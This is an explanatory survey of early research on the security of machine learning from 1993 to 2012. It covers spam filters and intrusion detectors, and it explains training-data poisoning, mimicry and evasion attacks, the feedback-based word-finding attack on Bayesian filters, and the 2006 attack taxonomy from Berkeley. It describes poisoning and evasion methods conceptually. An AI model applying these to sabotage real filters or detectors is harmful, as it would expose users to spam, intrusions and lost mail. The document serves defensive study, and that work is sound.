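# Early frameworks for the security of machine learning, 2004 to 2012

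## Learned filters, their errors and the assumptions an attacker can break

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, asked what happens to a program that learns from data when an opponent supplies some of the data. Between 2004 and 2012, a small group of researchers, mostly working on spam filters and intrusion detectors (programs that watch a computer or network for break-ins), developed a vocabulary for such attacks. They classified attacks by whether the attacker can influence training, what kind of failure results and how specific the attacker's aim is. Much of that vocabulary survives under newer names, and it covers many, though not all, current attacks on language models. Researchers have answered the paper's title question only for particular learning methods, facing attackers with particular knowledge and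 control over a particular share of the data.

### How a spam filter learns

To build a learned spam filter, somebody collects a few thousand old messages and labels each one as spam or as legitimate mail, which filter developers call "ham". This labelled collection is the training set. Raw text is awkward for a learning program to use, so a further step turns each message into a list of measurements, called features, such as whether the word "Viagra" occurs, how long the subject line is, and whether there is an attachment.

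The choice of features matters for security. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes several ways of measuring the same message body, such as marking each word as present or absent, or counting every run of n characters. A filter that marks words has no evidence about the misspelling "V1@gra" because it is a new word, but a filter that counts runs of three characters still finds "gra", which also appears in "Viagra".

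The learner is the training procedure, which takes the training set and produces a classifier, the rule that labels new messages. In the simplest filters, the classifier is little more than a tally. The learner counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate ones contained each word, and a new message gets the label that the counts for its words favor overall. Such filters are called Bayesian, after the rule of probability that combines the counts. The programmer Paul Graham built one from roughly 4,000 messages of each kind. According to the online outlet 150sec, Graham reported that his filter let through fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. Figures like these explain the enthusiasm for learned filters, although Graham was testing his own prototype.

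### Two kinds of error

By convention, "positive" means harmful. A false positive is a benign message that the classifier labels harmful, and a false negative is a harmful message that it labels benign. The false positive rate is the share of benign messages that the classifier blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful messages that it lets through. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so a designer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The right balance depends on the application. In email filtering, for example, losing a job offer is worse for most people than receiving an extra advertisement.

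*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes an e-mail virus detector that Blaine Nelson helped build as a student at Berkeley. Its first stage flagged any outgoing message that looked unlike normal mail. In tests on six viruses, this stage missed at most 2% of the viral messages, but it also flagged between 16.5% and 18.5% of the normal ones, too many for practical use. The designers added a second classifier, which compared each flagged message with the user's past mail and with known viruses. This reduced false positives to 1% or less but raised false negatives to between 2% and 4%.

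### What the learner minimises

A learner needs some criterion for preferring one classifier to another. The usual one, in the notation of Barreno and colleagues, is

f* = argmin over f ∈ Ω of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ], where the sum Σ runs over all pairs (x, y) in the training set X.

Here x stands for the features of one message and y for its true label, 1 if harmful and 0 if benign. A candidate classifier is written f, its output on that message f(x), and the set of candidates the learner may consider Ω. The loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the true label. The function ρ measures how complex the candidate is, and λ sets how much weight that complexity gets. "Argmin" denotes the candidate that makes the whole bracket smallest, which is called f*.

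A common loss is the squared error. If a candidate gives a spam message the score 0.9, the loss on that message is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01; if the score is 0.2, the loss is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The learner adds up these losses over the training set. The losses stand in for the harm that errors do to the user, which can rarely be specified exactly.

The term λρ(f) penalises complicated candidates, because a small total loss on the training messages does not ensure that a filter works on new ones. A lookup table that stores every training message with its label has zero loss on those messages but is useless on any other. This failure is called overfitting, and adding a penalty to avoid it is called regularisation. In a filter that gives each word a weight, ρ can simply be the sum of the squared weights, so that no word gets a large weight unless the evidence for it is strong.

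The weight λ also affects security, as Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006. A small λ lets the classifier follow the training data closely, including any data an attacker has supplied. A larger λ limits the attacker's influence, but it also limits the influence of legitimate data, so the filter adapts less readily to its user.

### The stationarity assumption

The formula refers only to old mail, but the user cares about new mail. Stationarity is the assumption that new messages come from the same probability distribution as the messages in the training set. If it holds, and the training set is large enough for the range of candidates in Ω, a classifier with a low loss on old mail will probably have a low loss on new mail.

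Strictly speaking, the stationarity assumption is false even without an attacker. People change jobs, take up hobbies and acquire new correspondents. Such changes are mostly slow and don't tend to occur where the classifier is weakest, but an attacker's changes do. Barreno and colleagues call the analysis of learning without stationarity the crux of the problem.

After training, a spammer can write differently and so break the assumption that new mail resembles the training set. Once spammers replace "Viagra" with "V1@gra", incoming mail contains a kind of message that the training set lacked. The classifier is still as accurate on old mail as before, but that accuracy no longer predicts how well it will filter new mail.

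An attacker can also tamper with the training data. Suppose that a training set holds 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and that the word "invoice" occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 40 of the legitimate ones. The word is then good evidence that a message is legitimate. Now a business rival sends the user 100 junk messages, all containing "invoice". The user correctly marks them as spam and retrains the filter. The word now occurs in 102 of 1,100 spam messages, about 9.3%, against 4% of the legitimate ones, so it has become evidence of spam, and the filter is more likely to discard real invoices. Every label in the training set is correct, and the learner has applied its formula correctly. But the rival wrote part of the data and will not be writing the user's future invoices, so the training set no longer resembles the mail that the filter needs to classify correctly.

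### Why retraining lets outsiders in

This second kind of tampering matters in practice because designers retrain filters on mail they did not pick themselves, as spam changes and an old classifier becomes less accurate. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, consider an organisation that trains SpamBayes, a widely used open-source filter, on all its users' mail and retrains it periodically, for instance every week.

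An outsider has no direct access to the training set but can send mail to the people whose mail goes into it. If the organisation retrains on everything it receives, the attacker's messages are included automatically. Labelling by hand does not keep them out, since they are spam and a careful person will label them as spam. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter gets wrong, which is harder but may well be possible. Nelson and colleagues limited their attacker, who can write any message body but not any header, and whose messages always enter the training set with the label "spam". They set aside the possibility that a user might inspect the training data and remove the attack messages.

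Some learners update continuously, without separate rounds of training. Barreno and colleagues observed that this flexibility may make an attack easier, because the classifier is always changing and the attacker can keep influencing how it changes. A gradual attack may also be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift.

Zdziarski's *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008) recalled that most people in the field had once believed that adaptive Bayesian filters could fight spam for them. Instead, by his account, filter authors and spammers kept adapting to each other.

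### Ideas borrowed from computer security

Statisticians had long studied errors in data. The Berkeley group added the computer security practice of stating whom a system has to withstand. An asset is something worth protecting, such as a computer or an inbox. A security goal is a requirement that, if violated, partly or wholly compromises an asset. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

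Security specialists commonly sort goals into a triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot learn what they have no right to know, integrity means that they cannot make unauthorised changes, and availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. Barreno and colleagues adapted integrity and availability to classifiers. Their integrity goal, which differs somewhat from the usual one, is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets. False negatives violate this goal because, for example, a virus that passes the filter can take over the machine behind it. False positives tend to violate the availability goal because the filter itself then withholds legitimate mail.

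The 2006 paper mentions in passing that an attacker who knows a classifier's decision boundary, the line between what it accepts and what it blocks, might be able to infer confidential facts about the training set. But the scheme had no category for such attacks until Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy violations in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, often knows something about the training set, and can generally compose any input. The attacker sometimes cannot choose the labels, as when a person assigns them by hand. Barreno and colleagues concede that it is difficult to see how the learner could learn anything useful if the attacker had complete control over all the training data, so most of their analysis deals with control over a smaller share. When unsure which assumption is right, they prefer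 to overestimate the attacker, as is common in security research. Nelson cautions that studying an attacker without any limits reveals little about how a system would fare against realistic ones, and may make learning look more hopeless than it is. He therefore examines attackers of several strengths, including the worst case.

The assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. In Nelson's version, a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Modern cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only a key secret, which they replace if it leaks.

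It is less clear what serves as the key in a learned filter. The training set is a poor candidate, though the obvious one, because outsiders wrote much of it and can guess a good part of the rest. Barreno and colleagues doubted how much a defender gains by trying to hide it. They also noted that knowing the algorithm can greatly help an attacker who is able to probe the classifier, i.e. to send it chosen inputs and see how it labels them. Mapping what the classifier accepts could take a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, but a few well-chosen probes might be enough for an attacker who knows the algorithm. Where many organisations run the same public classifier, an attacker can get a copy and test messages on it in private. In 2010, Nelson still considered it a difficult question how much secrecy a designer can reasonably count on.

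### Why spam, worms and intrusions came first

A spam filter uses much the same mathematics as a machine that reads handwritten addresses. People who address envelopes want the machine to work, but spammers and virus writers want the filter to fail, and many of them make their living by it. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity* (2021), a survey of the field, accordingly places the first observed attacks on learned systems in computer security.

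Machine learning came into security because existing defences handled new attacks poorly. Experts wrote the rules of intrusion detectors by hand, and those rules often missed new kinds of intrusion. Anti-virus companies needed a sample of each new virus before they could write a signature, a pattern for recognising it. Nelson describes how machines stayed unprotected for hours or days in the meantime, while the virus spread by e-mail. Worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, posed a similar problem. A detector that learned from traffic could respond much sooner, but attackers could send some of the traffic it learned from.

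Designers did not always see this. Nelson and his fellow students chose the features of their virus detector so that a virus could not easily disguise itself without slowing its spread. He writes that it did not occur to them that the training data might contain malicious messages. This oversight led to his first project on learning against an adversary.

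## Attacks and models before the taxonomy, 1993 to 2005

Theorists had considered malicious training data long before Nelson's virus detector. In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model in which a learner receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, produce a rule that is nearly always right. A year later, he allowed some examples to be wrong. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li asked how large a share of wrong examples any learner can tolerate.

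In Kearns and Li's model, each example is genuine with probability 1 − b; otherwise, an adversary chooses it freely. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of genuine examples and the internal state of the learner. Kearns and Li were mainly thinking of faulty hardware and careless teachers, but they assumed the worst case because they saw no good reason to expect such faults to follow a predictable pattern.

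The limit follows from a short argument. Suppose that two candidate rules for a spam filter agree on all mail except newsletters, which make up a share e of genuine messages. One rule treats newsletters as spam and the other treats them as legitimate. The attacker supplies only newsletters, always with the wrong label. Correctly labelled newsletters then make up a share (1 − b)e of the training set, and wrongly labelled ones a share b. If b = (1 − b)e, the learner receives equally many of each, and it would receive the same mixture if the other rule were the true one. It can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error rate of e. Solving for b gives

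b = e/(1 + e).

For e = 10%, b is about 9.09%. A training set of 1,100 messages might contain 1,000 genuine messages, 100 of them newsletters, plus 100 newsletters that the attacker has given the opposite label. For e = 1%, b is about 0.99%, or 10 messages in 1,010. So no learner can guarantee an error rate below 1% if an attacker may supply 1% of the training set. Kearns and Li measure errors on positive and negative examples separately, so their proof uses two disputed kinds of input, but the algebra is the same. An attacker with a larger share can have the same effect by passing on genuine examples part of the time. More data does not help, as *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* also notes, because the proportions stay the same.

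Malicious errors are much harder to tolerate than random ones. When errors only flip labels at random, some learners can cope with error rates close to one half. Under malicious errors, learners that see only one class of examples can tolerate even less than those that see both. For rules that require a particular combination of n yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li showed that such a learner can succeed only if the malicious error rate b is below e/(n − 1), where e is the error allowed in the learned rule. With 101 features and e = 10%, the limit is 0.1%.

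They also showed that, given enough data, a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples will probably keep its error below e as long as b is less than e/4, although finding that rule may take impractically long. The upper limit applies to learners that must work for every possible distribution of inputs, so a given filter may do better on the mail it receives. Theorists still study the model, for example in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). The model does not cover attacks that begin after training.

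### Attacks that look like normal behaviour

Intrusion detection researchers were worried about that attacker. Forrest and colleagues had built a detector that watches a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data. While the machine is not under attack, the detector records every run of six consecutive calls. Later it counts the runs that are not in its records, and a high count suggests an intrusion.

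*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) defined a mimicry attack as one in which an intruder who has taken over a program does damage through a sequence of calls that the detector accepts as normal. Such an attack exists exactly when the set of sequences that the detector accepts overlaps with the set of sequences that achieve the intruder's purpose. The second set is usually large, because the intruder can pad a harmful sequence with calls that have no effect or replace some calls with equivalent ones. For detectors like Forrest's, a program can quickly check whether the two sets overlap.

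Wagner and Soto tried this on pH, an open-source detector of the same type. They started with a known attack that had no variant pH would accept, but found one after changing the attack somewhat while keeping it harmful. They checked the new sequence against pH's records but did not run the attack.

They assumed that the intruder knows how the detector works, since the code of any popular detector will leak. They also assumed that he can take over a program without making a telltale call, which they admitted is not always true. Finally, they assumed that he knows most of the detector's records, because the same software behaves much the same on other machines, where he can study it. If so, the training data cannot serve as a secret key here either. In the same year, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) attacked an anomaly-based detector in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System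 Using Common Exploits*.

### Finding the words that defeat a spam filter

A simpler attack was to add innocent words to a spam message. In 2002 Paul Graham had argued that this would fail because neutral words do not outweigh incriminating ones, and spammers cannot know which words strongly suggest legitimate mail to each recipient, such as the names of friends.

John Graham-Cumming, the author of the open-source filter POPFile, tested whether adding words to spam could get it past his own filter, and presented the results at a conference at MIT in January 2004. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalled that only 0.04% of the messages with random words added got through. To get feedback, he then put a web bug in each message, a remote image that alerts the sender when somebody opens the message. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second Bayesian filter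 on the words he had added to it. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the first filter. He had learned these words from the filter's own decisions, though Paul Graham had thought an attacker could not know them.

Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, and a user can stop it by turning off remote images. But Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), pointed out that it might be worthwhile where many people share one filter. Their own attack used no feedback. They added either random dictionary words or common English words to one short spam message, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words. With 100 common words, SpamBayes labelled 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. With 100 dictionary words, it labelled none as legitimate but was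 unsure about 978. CRM114, another open-source filter, caught every message in both tests. When Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on the original spam message and repeated the test with 100 common words, 735 variants still passed as legitimate.

The SpamBayes result surprised people who worked on the filter, because common words should carry little weight either way. Meyer (2004) reran the test and reported in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a thread on the developers' mailing list, that 781 of 1,000 messages passed the filter with 100 common words added. However, his copy of the filter had given the original message a spam score of only 0.93, so the message was fairly easy to disguise. Meyer also doubted that Wittel and Wu had trained the filter sensibly. According to Graham-Cumming, others objected that the test messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian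 filters use heavily. Wittel and Wu had also asked for larger tests. Their experiment is good evidence that an attacker can sometimes guess useful words without access to the filter, but weak evidence about how often this works.

### Evasion as a problem of costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender gains from correct labels, loses from wrong ones and may also incur a loss for measuring a feature. The attacker gains if an altered message gets through, but loses something with each change, because every added word weakens the sales pitch and a message changed too much no longer sells anything. His best strategy is to find the change that gets the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and to leave the message alone if that loss would exceed his gain.

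A defender who knows these costs can work out the attacker's best change to any spam message, written A(x) for a message x. When a message x′ arrives, the defender asks which spam messages the attacker would have turned into it:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), where the sum runs over all x for which A(x) = x′.

P(x | spam) is the probability of x among spam messages before any tampering, and P_A is the probability afterwards. Suppose a message only just passes the old filter because it contains a few conspicuously innocent words. The new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that might have been altered to produce it, and may well block it.

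Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter, which used the standard word-counting method, naive Bayes, missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when a simulated attacker could add words, losing 1 point for each word and gaining 20 for each message that got through. The filter designed to account for the attacker's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

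This recovery assumes that the defender moves one step ahead of the attacker, and that the attacker plays optimally against the old classifier, unaware that the defender has replaced it. Both assumptions held in the experiment because Dalvi and colleagues programmed the attacker that way. They also assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that nobody has tampered with the original training set.

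When the game continued for more rounds, with some simplifications, it never settled in the version where the attacker added words. The innocent words added in one round appeared in so much spam that the next filter counted them as suspicious. The attacker then dropped them, which made them look innocent again, and so went back to using them.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker doesn't know the classifier's parameters, but he can send it any input and observe the label, as a spammer can with a test account. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. He also has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and a cost function that measures how far other messages depart from it. He wants the accepted message with the lowest cost, and he doesn't need to learn the whole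 classifier to find it. Lowd and Meek asked whether he can find it with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features, for instance as its square or cube.

Lowd and Meek's main results concern linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes filters, which give each feature a weight, add up the weighted features and flag an input if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker starts with a blocked input and an accepted one. He changes the features of the blocked input to match the accepted one, one at a time, until the label flips. The last feature he changed must have some weight, so he can search its values by repeated halving to find an input very close to the boundary. From there he measures how far each of the other features has to move to flip the label, which gives its relative weight. The lowest-cost evasion changes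 only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible cost, where the attacker can make ε as small as he likes by sending more queries.

Words in a message are harder to handle, because a word is either present or absent and the attacker can't change it by a small amount. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. If all changes count equally, though, the attacker can find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts from the accepted message and lists the changes that separate it from his ideal one. He undoes any change he can without getting blocked, and replaces any two changes with a single new one where the filter allows it. He stops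 when neither step works. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would help more than the two least useful current ones together, so a replacement would still be possible.

Lowd and Meek tested their method on real mail by training two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacking each filter 1,000 times with each of three word lists. More than half of the successful runs ended within 17% of the lowest cost, and the worst was 50% above it. Against naive Bayes, the median number of queries was about 261,000 with a dictionary of 23,000 words and about 25,000 with a list of 1,000 common words. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs, the attacker failed at the first step because no change to the body of the message revealed a word that mattered. Lowd and Meek had designed the method for ease of proof and expected that a spammer with some knowledge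 of filters would need far fewer queries. They left open whether what the spammer learned would still be useful after the filter was next retrained.

### No shared words for the attacks

By 2005, researchers had described several attackers precisely but shared few terms. Kearns and Li's adversary acts only through the training data. Dalvi and colleagues assumed clean training data, and their attacker gains nothing when the filter blocks legitimate mail. Wagner and Soto already wrote of "evasion attacks", and Wittel and Wu distinguished "weak" from "strong" statistical attacks by how well the attacker guesses which words to use.

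Some attacks fitted none of these descriptions well. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam used to train a filter, much as the business rival in the earlier example did with "invoice". SpamAssassin (2004), the project behind another open-source filter, said this attack works. Graham-Cumming reports that the share of blocked messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

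Graham-Cumming made two distinctions of his own, classing attacks as passive or active depending on whether the spammer gets feedback, and as type I or type II depending on whether he wants to get spam delivered or to have legitimate mail blocked. Neither distinction separates tampering with the training data from disguising a message. In 2006 he sent 341,700 extra spam messages, each with a single nonsense word as its body, to a filter that retrained on everything it received. The nonsense words diluted the filter's record of real spam words, and 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages got through. This attack and the addition of innocent words to a message are both type I by his definition, and he discussed both as "Bayesian poisoning". The Berkeley group would call the first causative, because the nonsense words changed the filter itself, and the second exploratory, because added words can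 fool a filter that never changes.

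## The 2006 taxonomy and its three axes

In March 2006, at a computer security conference in Taipei, Barreno and colleagues proposed a scheme that separates the two kinds of "Bayesian poisoning" Graham-Cumming had discussed together. Its three axes are influence (whether the attack affects training), security violation (the kind of failure it causes) and specificity (how narrow the attacker's aim is). Each axis has two main values, which gives eight classes of attack.

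The taxonomy's running example was an intrusion detector that labels each network event as normal or an intrusion. The scheme applies equally to spam filters, where the harmful input is a spam message.

### Attacks and intrusions

Barreno and colleagues use "attack" only for a hostile act against the learning system, though people in security often use it for any hostile act against a computer. They call a hostile act against the computer system that the learner protects an "intrusion". For example, a worm that breaks into a web server is an intrusion, while sending the detector misleading traffic so that it no longer recognises the worm is an attack.

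An intrusion and an attack on the learner can each happen without the other. A new worm may get past a detector because the training set contained nothing like it, in which case the detector has made an error but nobody has attacked it. Somebody who trains the detector to block a shop's customers has attacked the learner without breaking into anything. Barreno and colleagues also count attacks that do not aim to cause wrong labels, such as overloading the learner or getting it to reveal information about its internal state.

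The distinction between an attack and an intrusion is harder to apply to disguised inputs, because a worm that imitates normal traffic is both the intrusion and the means of attacking the detector. Barreno and colleagues depart from their own terminology once, in their introduction, where they write "attack" instead of "intrusion" when asking whether an adversary can manipulate a learning system "to permit a specific attack".

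### The three axes

In a causative attack, the attacker influences the training data to alter the training process. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and uses other techniques, such as probing the classifier or analysing it offline. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, regarded causative attacks as more fundamentally attacks on learning, because only a system that learns can be misled into forming a wrong model. Cleverly altered inputs, he argued, make many kinds of system perform badly. A spammer who misspells "Viagra", for instance, may also get past a filter with hand-written rules. Barreno still thought exploratory attacks worth studying, because learning algorithms produce rules with regularities that an attacker may be able to exploit.

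The second axis divides failures into integrity and availability violations. Under the 2006 definitions, an integrity attack results in false negatives, while an availability attack results in so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable. For instance, an attacker might cause an intrusion detector to reject so many legitimate connections to a website that the administrator switches the detector off.

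An attacker may want the intrusion detector switched off, since intrusions can then get in. Huang and colleagues describe the same motive for spammers. If a filter blocks a lot of legitimate mail, its user is likely to disable it and will then see the advertisements. So an attacker who wants to deliver spam may still choose an availability attack. The axis groups attacks by the failure they cause in the classifier, whatever the attacker hopes to gain.

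Specificity is a continuous scale. At the targeted end, the attacker cares about one particular input or a small set of them. At the indiscriminate end, the attacker has a more flexible goal, such as getting any false negative. An intruder who has to use one particular exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) is at the targeted end, one with five suitable exploits is somewhere in between, and one who will settle for any exploit that works is at the indiscriminate end. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues added that every axis is a spectrum, though this one especially so. Influence over training, for example, varies by degree, since an attacker may supply one training message in a thousand or one in ten.

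### Eight classes of attack on a spam filter

The 2010 journal version illustrates the scheme with four hypothetical scenarios, each in a targeted and an indiscriminate form. All concern a filter that classifies messages by their words.

| | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Train the filter to accept one particular spam message | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
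| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Train the filter to accept any one of several spam messages | Train the filter to block legitimate mail in general |
| **Exploratory, targeted** | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one particular inbox with replies to forged mail |
| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Disguise any spam message that will then get through | Flood any of several inboxes with replies to forged mail |

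Barreno and colleagues call the causative integrity scenario "the spam foretold". A spammer plans to send the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both texts use the same nine words, so a filter that records only which words occur cannot tell them apart. If the filter trains on the harmless text as legitimate mail, it will tend to accept the sales pitch later.

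The spammer must make sure the filter retrains before the campaign begins. His task is harder if his pitch needs words like "Viagra", which already count as strong evidence of spam. In a targeted attack, he has one particular message to deliver, while in an indiscriminate one he has many variants and needs the filter to accept any one of them.

The scenario also depends on how the user labels the harmless messages. Nelson and colleagues assumed that all of the attacker's messages enter the training set as spam, so the attacker they studied could not carry it out. Huang and colleagues thought it difficult to trick users into labelling spam as legitimate. They found it more realistic that a user might mistake a scrambled legitimate message with some spam-like elements for spam and label it that way. They therefore concentrated on attacks that make a spam filter block legitimate mail.

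The causative availability scenario, "the rogue filter", is an attack of that kind and works like the business rival's "invoice" messages in the earlier example. The attacker sends spam that also contains words from ordinary mail, so that the filter learns to treat those words as evidence of spam. He might try to block one particular message or a large part of legitimate mail.

In the exploratory integrity scenario, "the shifty spammer", a spammer changes his message without altering the filter. He may change the headers or replace common spam words with rarer synonyms. Feedback from the filter helps him, but heavy alterations weaken his sales pitch. If he doesn't mind which spam he delivers, he can modify messages from several campaigns and see which ones pass, though he must avoid sending so many trial messages that he could be detected.

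In the exploratory availability scenario, the attacker runs a large spam campaign with the victim's address forged as the sender's. The victim receives bounced messages, vacation replies and angry demands to stop, and can no longer find the legitimate mail among them. Barreno and colleagues say that most large-scale spammers could do this, although each victim requires a great many messages. Some filters already block bounces, so the campaign may have to be large enough to overwhelm the victim with vacation replies and hand-written answers alone.

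This flood affects the whole inbox, so the attacker cannot aim it at a particular message. Barreno and colleagues therefore apply the specificity axis to people here. A targeted attacker floods one chosen person's inbox, while an indiscriminate attacker floods the inbox of any of several people, for instance within an organisation he dislikes.

### How the definitions changed

Between 2006 and 2011, the Berkeley researchers kept their terms but changed two definitions. Barreno's May 2008 dissertation already has the wording that the journal printed in 2010.

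The 2006 taxonomy defined exploratory attacks as those that use probing or offline analysis to discover information. The 2010 definition covered attacks that "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training". Wittel and Wu's attack with common English words uses no feedback from the filter and so discovers nothing about it. Read strictly, the 2006 definition excludes this attack. The 2010 definition includes it, and Barreno and colleagues list it among the exploratory integrity attacks.

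The newer definition also has a gap. Barreno points out in his dissertation that a hospital's spam filter trained on medical staff's mail may hold sensitive medical information. An attacker who probes the filter for this information learns something about it but need not exploit any misclassification, so he is exploratory under the 2006 definition but not under the 2010 one. In 2011, Huang and colleagues returned to the older wording and extended it to cover information about the training data, but their explanation repeats the 2010 description of an attacker who sends inputs to a finished classifier and may observe its decisions.

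The definition of availability attacks changed between 2006 and 2010. In the 2006 version, an availability attack causes so many errors, counting both false negatives and false positives, that the system is effectively unusable. Barreno and colleagues therefore called availability attacks a broader class than integrity attacks. In the 2010 version, availability attacks "cause denial of service, usually via false positives", and the introduction describes them simply as aiming at false positives. Huang and colleagues give the 2006 definition in their list of terms, but directly below it they describe an availability violation as a denial of service in which the filter wrongly blocks benign inputs.

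The 2006 definitions leave some successful attacks off the second axis. Suppose two firms are bidding for a contract, and one sends the client spam containing words it expects in the other's bid. The client's filter trains on this spam and later blocks the bid, but still handles all other mail correctly. Under the 2006 definitions, this is not an availability attack, because one lost message does not make a filter unusable, and it is not an integrity attack, because no harmful message got through as a result. Under the 2010 definition, it is a targeted causative availability attack. Huang and colleagues also call attacks of this kind causative availability attacks, so in practice they follow the later definition even though they give the earlier one.

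Some attacks move the other way. A poisoned filter might deliver all legitimate mail but also let through 60 of every 100 spam messages, and its user may well give up on it. Under the 2006 definitions this is an integrity attack and arguably also an availability attack, since the errors have made the filter useless. The 2010 wording suggests integrity alone, although "usually" allows for exceptions. The later definition is easier to apply because the kind of error the attacker wants is normally enough to distinguish the two violations. The earlier one also requires a judgment about how many errors make a system unusable.

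The way specificity was applied also changed, though less visibly. In the 2006 table, a targeted causative availability attack makes the system unusable "for one person or service". In the 2010 table, it blocks a certain message. An attack that makes one user's filter block most of that user's legitimate mail is therefore targeted under the 2006 table, because it affects one person, but indiscriminate under the 2010 table, because it affects messages of all kinds. The 2010 table fits the definition of the axis better, since both versions of the definition refer to inputs and do not mention people.

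### Are the axes independent?

Barreno and colleagues claimed in 2010 that each of the three axes "operates independently", and concluded that there are at least eight distinct classes of attack. The axes are probably independent in the sense that an attacker can in principle combine any value on one with any value on the others. But the meaning of one axis sometimes depends on another, and some combinations are much easier to achieve than others.

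Specificity works differently for integrity and availability violations. An indiscriminate integrity attacker succeeds if any one of his many messages gets through, so he has more ways to succeed than a targeted attacker, who has to deliver a particular message. An indiscriminate availability attacker has to make the filter fail on a large share of legitimate mail, which is often harder than blocking one message. "Indiscriminate" therefore means "any" in the integrity column and something closer to "most" in the availability column. The 2006 table has the same difference, describing indiscriminate causative attacks on integrity as permitting at least one intrusion and those on availability as creating enough errors to make the learner unusable.

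The exploratory availability class is the weakest part of the scheme. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues gave it one entry in their table, while every other pairing of influence and violation had separate entries for targeted and indiscriminate attacks. The entry reads "Find a set of points misclassified by the learner", which leaves out how finding these points would make the system unusable. Their discussion of the table gives examples of the other pairings but none of this one.

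The forged-mail scenario of 2010 does not fill the gap. Barreno and colleagues say that the unwanted replies are not spam, so a filter that delivers them has classified them correctly. The attacker does not exploit a misclassification or discover anything about the filter, and he could flood an inbox that had no filter. A filter can help the victim by blocking the bounces. The flood does not target the learner, so it is not an attack by the terms of the 2006 paper.

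Barreno and colleagues had the same difficulty when they surveyed published work. The only example they listed of an exploratory availability attack was a study of ordinary denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker makes a computer or network unavailable, typically by overwhelming it with traffic. They noted that almost any denial-of-service attack on a system that does not learn would fit the class, but that exploratory availability attacks on learning components "are not common". They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but has no control over training would find other methods more effective.

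They then offered two hypothetical cases that involve a learning system more directly. One concerns an intrusion prevention system, which detects intrusions and blocks the machines they come from. An attacker sends it intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, and the system blocks that machine. This had been the main exploratory availability scenario in Barreno's dissertation, under the title "the mistaken identity". The journal version still uses that title as the heading for the forged-mail scenario, although its table calls the scenario "the unwanted reply".

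The innocent machine loses its connection, but the classifier may have identified the intrusions correctly. The weakness is the policy of blocking whichever machine appears to have sent them. A system with hand-written detection rules and the same policy would be just as vulnerable.

The other case concerns spam filters that analyse pictures to find advertisements, which can take much longer than analysing text. An attacker could send many messages with images, so that the filter falls behind and delays legitimate mail or perhaps even blocks it. This comes closer to an attack on the learner, because the attacker exploits the time the classifier takes to run. It also shows why the 2010 definition attributes denial of service only "usually" to false positives, since the user can lose mail even if the filter labels every picture correctly. But because the attacker does not exploit misclassification,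 the case does not meet the 2010 definition of an exploratory attack.

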